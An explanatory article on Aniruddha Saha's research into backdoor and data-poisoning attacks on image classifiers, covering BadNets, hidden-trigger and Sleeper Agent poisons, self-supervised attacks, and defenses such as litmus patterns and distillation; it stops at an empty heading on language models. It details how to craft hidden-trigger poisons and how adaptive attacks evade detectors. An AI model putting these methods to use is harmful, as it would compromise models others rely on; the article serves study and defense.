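# Aniruddha Saha's research from backdoors in image models to language model safety

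## Saha's career and the basics of poisoned training data

Aniruddha Saha is a machine learning researcher who has worked mostly on the security of image-recognition models and, since 2023, also on language models. Saha's main subject is the backdoor attack, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. Saha earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), advised by the computer vision researcher Hamed Pirsiavash, and defended the dissertation on 18 November 2022, according to UMBC's *PhD Defense* (2022). In *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, Saha (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor under practical conditions, whether large public image collections are safe to train on, and how to detect a backdoored model efficiently.

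Saha next became a postdoc in the machine learning group led by Tom Goldstein, a member of Saha's dissertation committee, at the University of Maryland, College Park. The university now lists Saha among the group's former members. *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember* (Li, Geiping and colleagues, 2025) lists Saha, a co-author, as an "Independent Researcher". On a homepage online in December 2025, Saha gave the postdoc as the most recent position and was looking for a research job in academia or industry.

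### Training, fine-tuning and features

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class it knows, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". To train it, a developer collects images with known labels and adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the predictions move closer to the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal as

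Θ* = argmin_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ is its label, and the loss L measures how far the prediction is from the label. The developer then checks accuracy on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training.

The formula has no term for where an image came from or whether its label is right, so training fits a tampered example as readily as a clean one. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the usual training procedure gives more weight to inputs on which the model currently does badly, so a few odd examples can have more influence than their number suggests.

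A deep network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of color, and later ones combine these into more complex shapes. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers (2,048 in the widely used InceptionV3 network) called the image's features, or its embedding. The last layer only draws boundaries between classes in this feature space, so two images with nearly the same features get nearly the same prediction, even if a person would see a dog in one and a fish in the other.

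Training a large network from scratch can take weeks on many processors, so people often download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it. This is called fine-tuning, a form of transfer learning. Using a small set of images for the new task, the user retrains the last layer or layers and keeps the other weights, or sometimes slightly adjusts all the weights. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes a common version in which the user downloads a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes the images for the new task from the web, without checking either the model or the images.

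### Attacks at training time and at test time

The most studied attack on image classifiers, called evasion, happens at test time. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input, often by changes too small to see, so that the model misclassifies it. The jailbreaks in Saha's later work on language models also happen at test time.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. It suits attackers who cannot alter the inputs they want misclassified. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can send its own messages to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

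Early poisoning attacks lowered a model's overall accuracy, which the victim soon notices. A targeted attack makes the model fail on one or a few particular inputs. A backdoor attack makes it fail on any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, a paper that Saha co-authored, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) observe that targeted and backdoor attacks generally need to poison a smaller share of the data, called the poisoning rate, than attacks on overall accuracy do.

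### BadNets and the sticker on the stop sign

Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor attack that most later work, including Saha's, builds on. Their main demonstration used a detector for US traffic signs, with 8,612 images of stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

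The attacker takes training images of stop signs (the source class), pastes the trigger patch on each, and changes the label to "speed limit" (the target class). Saha and colleagues write the pasting step as s̃ = s ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where s is the source image, p is the patch, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The altered images are added to the clean ones, and training runs as usual. The clean stop signs still have the right label, so the patch distinguishes the two groups, and the network learns to connect it with "speed limit". To use the backdoor, the attacker later puts the patch on a real sign as a sticker.

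| Model | Clean images, average accuracy | Clean speed-limit signs, accuracy | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The last column gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the backdoored model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a physical trigger can activate a backdoor trained with digitally pasted ones.

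Some of the damage does not show in the averages. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. Someone might have noticed the drop by comparing the model with one that had no backdoor, but a customer who had only the backdoored model could not have made that comparison.

How realistic this is depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious trainer, who can poison the data and change anything else about the training. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, they sometimes had to change the training settings to make the attack work, and they report success with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set. A trainer can easily do both, but a stranger who posts images online has no control over the settings and would struggle to supply 10% of anyone's training data.

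### Why inspection can catch it

A victim who looks through the training images can also spot a BadNets attack, because the poisoned images are stop signs labeled "speed limit" and each has a visible patch as its trigger. Saha and colleagues called such attacks "not very practical" for this reason.

Turner and colleagues tested how much inspection it takes to find the poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it on a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. They then ranked the images by loss, since a classifier trained on clean data should have a high loss on mislabelled images. The 300 highest-ranked images contained about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The ranking missed most of the poisoned images, but an inspector who found 20 mislabelled images with the same pattern in the corner could then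 search the rest of the training set for that pattern.

The obvious way for an attacker to keep every label correct is to add the trigger only to images already in the target class, but this failed when Turner and colleagues tried it. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. The network can recognize a correctly labelled bird from the bird itself, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. They got around this by distorting the birds slightly, which made them hard to classify and pushed the network to rely on the trigger. However, the trigger was still present in the training images, though fainter.

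*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also distinguishes between the two kinds of poison, noting that checking labels and clustering features can expose mislabelled examples, but that correctly labelled ones are far harder to detect.

### Poison Frogs and correct labels

By 2018, Shafahi and colleagues, including Goldstein, had found a way to poison a network without a trigger. They used clean-label poisons, which are tampered training examples whose labels look correct to a human.

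Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to take one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, for a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and searches for an image x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features of an image. The first term pulls the features of the new image towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between them. The result looks like a dog, so an honest labeller calls it a dog. Retraining then has to put it on the dog side of the boundary, although its features lie among the fish, and as the boundary swings round to take it in, the target fish next to it goes over as well.

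When the victim retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, one poisoned image was enough for the attack to work. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time, while accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the downloaded network and its weights, though not the rest of the training data. The retrained layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. The researchers warn that a perfect success rate should not be expected in general.

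Poisoning was much harder when the victim retrained all the network's layers. A single poison failed because the network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned image had the features of its own class again. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons made from varied base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. This succeeded about 60% of the time in a test where the goal was to make the network classify a bird as a dog. The victim network still started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended clean-label poisoning to networks trained from random weights.

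The poison works only on the photograph it was built for, which the attacker must have in advance. Shafahi and colleagues saw an advantage in this approach because nobody has to tamper with the input at test time, which matters where a guard is watching the camera. A backdoor requires the attacker to add a trigger to the input at test time, but it works on images the attacker has never seen. Saha's first backdoor paper, in 2019, aimed to combine correct labels with a reusable trigger.

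### Two routes to a backdoored model

An attacker can deliver a backdoor through the training data or through the model itself. In the first case, the attacker posts poisoned images online and waits for someone to download them. Souri and colleagues study the case where the victim downloads only a few. They note that an earlier clean-label backdoor attack succeeded just over 10% of the time with 25 poisons in the training set. Their own method uses an image generator to produce better starting images for the attack, and the resulting poisons got past all seven defenses they tried. Their threat model still gives the attacker access to the training set and, in the baseline experiments, knowledge of the victim's network design, though someone posting images on the open web will often have neither.

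In the model route, the victim downloads a finished network or pays someone to train one, and the supplier has planted the backdoor. The attacker can do far more this way, even set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues studied how people obtained models in 2017 from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository. An attacker could edit its wiki to add a model or redirect a link. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, the digital fingerprint that lets a user verify a file. Another model's checksum did not match its file, probably because of an innocent oversight, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

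Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove such a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign detector, retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, and then tested it on Swedish signs with the trigger. The trigger reduced its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a network derived from a model without the backdoor. The attacker could widen the gap by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger, but this also somewhat lowered accuracy on clean signs. The backdoor was weaker in the Swedish model than in the US detector. It caused more errors but did not make the model give an answer the attacker had chosen.

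On either route, the victim's natural safeguard is to measure accuracy on clean test images, but these don't carry the trigger, so the score doesn't reflect how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Turner and colleagues define the attack success rate as the probability that the model gives the target label to an image from another class once the trigger is on it. The victim would need to know the trigger to measure this. Clean-label attacks on a single photograph are no easier to detect from test accuracy. Even if the photograph were among Shafahi and colleagues' 1,099 test images, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

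Attackers also have reason to keep accuracy on clean data high, because a victim who sees poor accuracy will not deploy the model. In the Swedish experiment, the backdoored network was 2.2 points more accurate on clean signs than the other network, so a user choosing between them on that basis would have picked the backdoored one.

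## 2019 to 2020: hidden triggers in correctly labelled images and a test for backdoored models

Saha and colleagues designed the hidden trigger attack to get past the visual inspection that catches BadNets. The poisoned images in the hidden trigger attack have correct labels and contain no trigger, yet a model trained on them misclassifies images of the source class once the attacker adds the trigger to them. The attacker can keep the trigger secret until then.

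### Building a poison without the trigger

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture t from the target class, such as a bee, and a picture s from the source class, such as a lighter. Pasting the trigger on the lighter gives s̃. The attacker then searches for a poisoned image z that solves

min_z ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖²  subject to  ‖z − t‖_∞ < ε

where f gives the features of an image. Minimizing the first expression brings the features of z close to those of the lighter with the trigger. The condition keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the bee picture. In most experiments ε was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so z still looks like a bee and "bee" is the correct label. Poison Frogs used a similar match between features, but to one particular photograph with no trigger on it.

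A single poison made this way might work only for that one lighter, with the trigger in that one position. To make the backdoor reusable, Saha and colleagues built many poisons together. At each step, they pasted the trigger at random positions on new source images and paired each poison with a triggered image that had similar features. They then adjusted each poison to bring its features closer to those of its paired image. Over thousands of steps, the poisons came to cover much of the region of feature space where triggered source images lie. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

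The victim retrains only the last layer of the network that computes f, on data that include the poisons. That layer receives only features, and a poison's features resemble those of a lighter with the trigger, but its label is "bee". To fit the poisons, training has to move the boundary between the classes until their region is on the bee side. When the attacker later shows the model a real lighter with the trigger, its features fall in the same region and the model classifies it as a bee. The attack works even though the victim never sees the trigger's pixels during training, because the last layer is trained only on features. Lighters without the trigger have somewhat different features, so the model still classifies nearly all of them as lighters.

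### How well it worked

For the main experiment, Saha and colleagues picked ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and trained a two-class model for each pair, with 800 clean images per class and 100 poisons. The trigger was a square of random colors that covered less than 2% of the image. The poisoned models were 98.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 99.3% for models trained without poisons. On source images with the trigger, the poisoned models were 43.7% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the models trained without poisons. With only two classes, every error on these images is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate was about 56%, though it varied a lot from pair to pair.

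Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. When Saha and colleagues used BadNets poisons instead, accuracy on triggered images was 42.4%. Trigger size had a much larger effect. Halving the trigger's width raised this accuracy to 63.0%, and doubling the original width lowered it to 11.8%, partly because a large patch can cover the object.

The attack got weaker when the victim retrained more of the network. Saha and colleagues tested poisons made from the features of an earlier layer. Accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three. As with Poison Frogs, retraining changes the features that the poisons were made to match.

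The attack was also harder in models with more classes. In a model with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63.4% of the time with 1,000. In a 20-class model, where the trigger was meant to work on images from every other class instead of just one, the success rate was 30.7%.

The poisoning rate in these experiments can be measured against the whole training set or against the target class. The 100 poisons in the main experiment were about 6% of the training set but 11% of the images labelled as the target class. In the 1,000-class model, 400 poisons were well under a tenth of a percent of the training set but a large share of one class. The share of the class is the more useful number for an attacker who posts pictures of bees and hopes that a victim collects them.

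### The spectral signatures filter

Since the poisons pass visual inspection, Saha and colleagues also tried an automatic filter called spectral signatures, which other researchers published in 2018. It computes the features of all the images in a class and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then removes the images that lie furthest out along this direction. This works if the poisons form a separate cluster from the clean images.

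The test favored the defender, who knew which class contained the poisons. For each of the ten pairs, the filter removed 135 images from a set of 800 clean images and 100 poisons. It removed no poisons in eight pairs, 8 in another, and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisons on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine pairs. In the eight pairs where it removed no poisons, the victim still lost 17% of the clean target images. Saha and colleagues attributed the failure to the small difference between the features of the poisons and those of the clean target images.

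### The 2021 benchmark

In these experiments the attacker knew exactly which network the victim would use. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested several attacks under the same, more realistic conditions. Goldstein, whose group Saha later joined, was a co-author. In the transfer learning test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the hidden trigger attack succeeded 10.0% of the time when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network (the white-box setting) and 9.5% of the time when the victim used a different network design (the black-box setting). The researchers' online leaderboard gives the same figures, but an appendix to the paper lists 2.0% and 4.0%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though low in both versions.

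The 10% is not directly comparable with the 56% from 2019. The benchmark model chose among ten classes instead of two. The victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network than the AlexNet of the 2019 experiments, and had pretrained it on a separate collection, CIFAR-100. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8, compared with 16 in 2019, and had 25 poisons in a training set of 2,500 images. These made up 1% of the whole set but 10% of one class, and the share of poisoned images within the class was close to that of 2019. A lack of poisons does not seem to explain the low rate, since it was still 10% when Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250.

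They also ran the attack in a setup close to Saha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, but with all ten classes, and then changed the conditions. Each figure comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of up to about five percentage points.

| Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2019 setup (AlexNet, 800 poisons, 8×8 trigger) | 69% |
| Trigger of 5×5 pixels | 33% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 25% |
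| ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | 18% |
| Random crops and flips of the images in pretraining | 11% |
| Poisons made with AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the 2019 result under the original conditions. But the attack depended on conditions that the attacker does not control, since victims routinely crop and flip training images to improve accuracy. The comparison also helps to rule out overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning images as an explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues had criticized earlier tests for using the same images in both stages, but with ResNet-18, the attack was no weaker when the pretraining data was separate.

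The other attacks were also fragile. Bullseye Polytope, which targets a single photograph and uses no trigger, succeeded 85% of the time in the white-box test but only 8.5% in the black-box test. The hidden trigger attack's 9.5% was the highest success rate among the five attacks in the black-box test.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at how many images an attacker could realistically supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and noted where the first 100 results came from. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled a leading source could therefore supply close to the 10% or 11% of a class used in the experiments, but an unknown person with a new website probably could not.

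### Sleeper Agent and guided diffusion

Later attacks kept the hidden trigger but did not require the victim to start from a known network. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) targets victims who train a network from random weights. Matching features is of little use here because the victim's features do not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisoned images.

Sleeper Agent instead matches gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights. The attacker trains a stand-in network and works out which change to its weights would make it assign triggered source images to the target class. The attacker then alters the poisons so that training on them, with their correct labels, pushes the weights in the same direction. In symbols, the attacker minimizes

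1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

where ∇L_train is the average gradient from the poisons and ∇L_adv is the gradient that would teach the backdoor. The expression is zero when the two point the same way. Souri and colleagues also chose images with large gradients as the starting material and retrained the stand-in network several times while making the poisons. Without these two additions, the success rate in one test fell from 85% to 34%.

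With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Souri and colleagues' Sleeper Agent attack succeeded 80.5% of the time on average across three network designs trained from scratch, compared with 4.1% for the hidden trigger attack. Saha and colleagues' main results for the hidden trigger attack came from random pairs of classes, and hand-picked pairs gave nearly the same accuracy on triggered images (42.8%). Souri and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it works only on hand-picked pairs.

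Sleeper Agent still works less well when the attacker doesn't know the design of the victim's network. Its average success rate was about 30% when Souri and colleagues made the poisoned images with a single ResNet-18 and the victim used another design. The rate rose to 54% when they used several stand-in networks, none of which shared the victim's design.

In the guided-diffusion paper that Saha co-authored, Souri and colleagues tried to reduce the number of poisons an attack needs. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. They steered it towards images that clearly belong to the chosen class and, more weakly, towards images that would make good poisons. They then applied Sleeper Agent to the results and kept the most promising ones. With only 25 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack succeeded 35.3% of the time, compared with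 13.4% for Sleeper Agent alone and 1.1% for the hidden trigger attack. People who sorted the generated images into the ten classes, before Sleeper Agent was applied, agreed with the intended label 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images.

The attack takes considerable resources because the attacker has to train the generator on all or much of the victim's training set and generate many more poisons than the attack uses. The defenses also worked better than the claim that the attack bypasses all seven suggests. With 50 poisons, the spectral signatures filter, which had failed against the hidden trigger attack, reduced the success rate the most, from 47.7% to 16.2%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 92.2% to 90.1%, a significant loss but one that some users would accept.

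### A quick test for downloaded models

A user who downloads a finished model has no training images to filter. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for this case that needs only the model. The user runs the model on a few specially made images, called litmus patterns, and a small classifier uses the outputs to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

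To make the patterns, Kolouri and colleagues first trained a large number of networks, about half of them with backdoors. They then optimized the patterns z₁, …, z_M and the classifier h together:

min_{z,h} Σₙ L( h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ(zₘ) is the list of class scores that network n gives for pattern m, and g joins these lists into one. The label cₙ records whether network n has a backdoor, and the loss L measures how wrong the classifier's prediction is. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Training uses the networks as examples and adjusts the pixels of the patterns as if they were weights. Kolouri and colleagues think that each pattern becomes a mixture of many possible triggers, so a network with a backdoor is likely to react to some part of it.

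They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and network type, and tested the patterns on networks with triggers that had not been used to create the patterns. They report the results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

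| Networks tested | Ten litmus patterns | Ten random noise images | Neural Cleanse baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like networks | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like networks | 0.96 | 0.58 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.54 | – |

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest change that makes a model assign images of one class to another. A backdoor should make such a change unusually easy to find. Kolouri and colleagues compared their patterns with their own simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which was given the trigger's size and tried every pair of classes, so the AUC scores in the last column do not measure how well the original method works. Neural Cleanse can miss hidden triggers. Souri and colleagues adapted it to look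 for Sleeper Agent's backdoors, and it flagged none.

Checking one traffic-sign network with the litmus patterns took about 20 milliseconds, against about 30 minutes for the baseline. The 20 milliseconds exclude the time needed to train around 2,000 networks beforehand for each new dataset. Patterns made with one type of network also worked on others, though less well.

All the backdoors in these tests were BadNets backdoors, with visible triggers and wrong labels, and they worked more than 90% of the time. Kolouri and colleagues did not test their patterns on networks backdoored with Saha's hidden trigger attack. Half of the networks had backdoors, which is surely far more than among real downloads. On Tiny-ImageNet, the test classified 95.8% of the networks correctly with five patterns. If the error rate were the same for clean and backdoored networks, and one download in a hundred had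 a backdoor, a user would get about four false alarms for every backdoor caught. That may be acceptable for such a fast test if the user follows up each alarm with a slower check.

Kolouri and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the patterns and the classifier and trains backdoored networks with an extra penalty whenever the classifier detects them. These networks evaded the test. Kolouri and colleagues argue that such full access is often impractical for an attacker. They also found that the evasive networks' outputs still differed from those of clean networks, so a more complex classifier might catch them, but they left this for future work. Their argument about access holds only if the defender keeps the patterns secret. A model repository could do this by running the test on its own servers, but if it published the patterns so users could run the test,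 attackers could download them too.

Saha later worked on a defense for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small squares. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) located the region of each test image that most influenced the prediction, covered it with a black square and ran the model again. On a standard vision transformer, this cut the hidden trigger attack's success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On a ResNet-50, the defense lowered accuracy by ten points without reducing the attack's success rate, because it could not locate the trigger. The user also has to guess the trigger's approximate size, and running the model twice doubles the time per image, according to the paper's supplement.

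## From 2021: poisoned unlabelled images and the debate on foundation models

Saha's 2019 attack worked best when the attacker knew the victim's network, and it became less effective under the more realistic conditions of the 2021 benchmark. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues described an attacker who has no control over training and doesn't need to know the network's design or settings. The attacker pastes a visible trigger on pictures of one category, posts them online, and hopes that someone's download script collects some of them. The paper appeared in 2022 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

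The victim uses self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images and takes the training signal from the images themselves. Datasets can be much larger because nobody has to label them. Saha and colleagues cite SEER, a model trained on one billion random public images from Instagram. Inspecting a billion images would take about as much work as labelling them, so the attacker has little reason to hide the trigger. The attacker also has no labels to falsify.

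### How the network learns the trigger

MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, the three methods that proved vulnerable, all start by making two altered views of the same image, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colors. They then train the network to give both views similar features. In simplified form, training minimizes

Σₓ ‖f(a(x)) − f(a′(x))‖²

where x is an image, a and a′ are two random alterations, and f gives the features. Each method adds something to this, partly to stop the network from giving every image the same features. MoCo v2, for instance, also pushes the features of different images apart.

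To match the views, the network has to find something they share. This can be hard when one view of a Rottweiler shows the head and the other a hind leg. The trigger looks almost the same wherever it appears, so a network that detects it can match the views easily. Since the attacker added the trigger only to images of Rottweilers, the network learns to associate it with the breed.

The victim then trains a small classifier on these features, using a few clean, correctly labelled images. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of something else, the picture's features become similar to those of Rottweilers, so the classifier labels it a Rottweiler.

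Saha and colleagues offered this account as a hypothesis and tested it against another. A crop can cut the trigger out of one view and leave it in the other, so the attack might instead work because training pulls the trigger's features towards those of a dog without a trigger. The test showed that the attack evidently needs the trigger in both views. When the trigger could appear in only one, the classifier with MoCo v2 mistook an average of 52 triggered images for the target category, compared with 461 in the normal attack and 23 for a model without poisons.

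Putting the trigger on only one category also matters. When Saha and colleagues put it on 5% of all training images, chosen at random, accuracy on triggered images was about five points lower than for a clean model. The targeted attack lowered accuracy almost as much with a tenth as many poisoned images, and caused the model to misclassify many of the triggered images as a category the attacker chose.

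### The ImageNet-100 results

The main experiment used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories with about 130,000 training images. For each of ten target categories, Saha and colleagues pasted a trigger on half of the category's images, which made about 650 poisons, or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained the final classifier on 1% of the images, with their labels, and then counted false positives, meaning how many of the 4,950 test images from other categories it assigned to the target.

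| Training method | Accuracy on clean images, clean model | Accuracy on clean images, poisoned model | False positives with trigger, clean model | False positives with trigger, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 59.0% | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
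| Masked autoencoder | 64.2% | 64.6% | 13 | 82 |

The averages correspond to attack success rates of about 29% for BYOL, 17% for MSF and 9% for MoCo v2, but results varied widely between categories. BYOL produced 3,682 false positives when the target was gas masks and only 289 when it was vacuum cleaners. MSF misclassified 2,520 triggered images as ambulances but only 14 as Rottweilers, so the attack failed in that case. An attacker who posts only one set of images could easily fail too.

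As with earlier backdoors, accuracy on clean images did not reveal the attack. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifier on 10% of the clean labelled images instead of 1%, average false positives rose for all three vulnerable methods, to 1,872 for BYOL. The extra labels did not help because the backdoor is in the features, which this last stage of training does not change.

Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that do not compare two views. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to tell how far an image is rotated. Their resistance fits the hypothesis, but they are so inaccurate that few users would accept them as a defense. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, look like a better choice. However, Saha and colleagues retrained the whole masked autoencoder on clean labelled images, while for the other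 methods they trained only the classifier on top. They note that either the method or the extra retraining could explain the result.

### What the distillation defense costs

Saha and colleagues also proposed cleaning a poisoned network through knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). If the student is trained only on clean images, it has no chance to learn how the teacher responds to the trigger.

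They used CompRess, an earlier method by Saha's three co-authors. For each clean image, it measures how similar the teacher's features are to those of a random set of other images, called anchors, and turns the similarities into probabilities pⱼ. It does the same with the student's features to get qⱼ, and trains the student to minimize

Σₓ Σⱼ pⱼ(x) log( pⱼ(x) / qⱼ(x) )

which is zero when the student places every image in the same neighborhood as the teacher does. No labels are necessary. The test used MoCo v2 and a stronger attack, with the trigger on every training image of the target category, or 1% of the dataset.

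| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defense | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
| Distilled with 25% of the data | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distilled with 10% of the data | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distilled with 5% of the data | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |

With a quarter of the data, the defense almost completely removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. With 5%, accuracy fell by 18 points. The distilled model was then less accurate than the poisoned one even on triggered images, although its errors were no longer skewed toward the attacker's category. A user with so little clean data would lose a lot of accuracy to guard against an attack that may never happen.

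Collecting the clean images also takes a lot of work. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 images, and someone has to make sure that none of them carries a trigger. A quarter of SEER's data would be 250 million. Saha and colleagues did not test whether a larger dataset needs the same share of clean images or only a similar number. The defense is practical at web scale only if a similar number is enough.

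Later researchers improved both the attack and the defense. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-Supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues introduced CTRL, which replaces the visible patch with a faint change spread over the whole image. PatchSearch, the method in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), uses the poisoned model to find suspicious training images, which the user can remove before training again. This doesn't require any images known to be clean.

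### Does the share or the number of poisons matter?

Saha and colleagues found that the attack on MoCo v2 weakened as they used fewer poisons. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the poisoned model produced hardly more false positives than a clean one, which they list as a limitation. Yet they also suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset. That would be far less than 0.05% of the images, so the suggestion can only be right if the number of poisons matters more than their share.

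The 650 poisoned images were 0.5% of ImageNet-100, but they would be 0.000065% of a billion images. One person could post 650 images, but an attacker would need five million to poison 0.5% of a billion.

The experiment on poisoning rates cannot settle the question because the dataset size stayed the same. Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.05% reduced both the number of poisoned images, from about 650 to 65, and the share of the target category that carried the trigger, from a half to a twentieth.

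Another experiment in the paper, on the full ImageNet collection of 1.3 million images, gives a better comparison. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweilers, which made up 0.1% of the dataset. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, or about 2% of the test images from other categories. On ImageNet-100, poisoning a whole category had taken about the same number of images and produced an average success rate of 34%. The attack was therefore much less effective in a dataset ten times larger, which suggests that the poisoned share of the dataset matters. But this was a single run with one category and one trigger, and the classifier had 1,000 possible categories. It labelled many of the triggered images as Dobermans or other breeds of dog, which the count excludes.

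In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, which Saha and colleagues cite as concurrent work, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models like CLIP, which learn from images paired with captions. They planted a backdoor by poisoning 300 pairs in a dataset of three million, using fewer than half of Saha's 650 poisoned images and a fiftieth of the poisoning rate. The two attacks are not equivalent, because the attacker on CLIP also writes the captions and can use them to link the trigger directly to the target.

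Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) then asked whether anyone could get poisoned images into such a dataset, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses, and a person who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, at about $60. This would be 40,000 images, about 60 times as many as Saha and colleagues used, but a poisoning rate of 0.5% would take two million.

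### Evidence from language models

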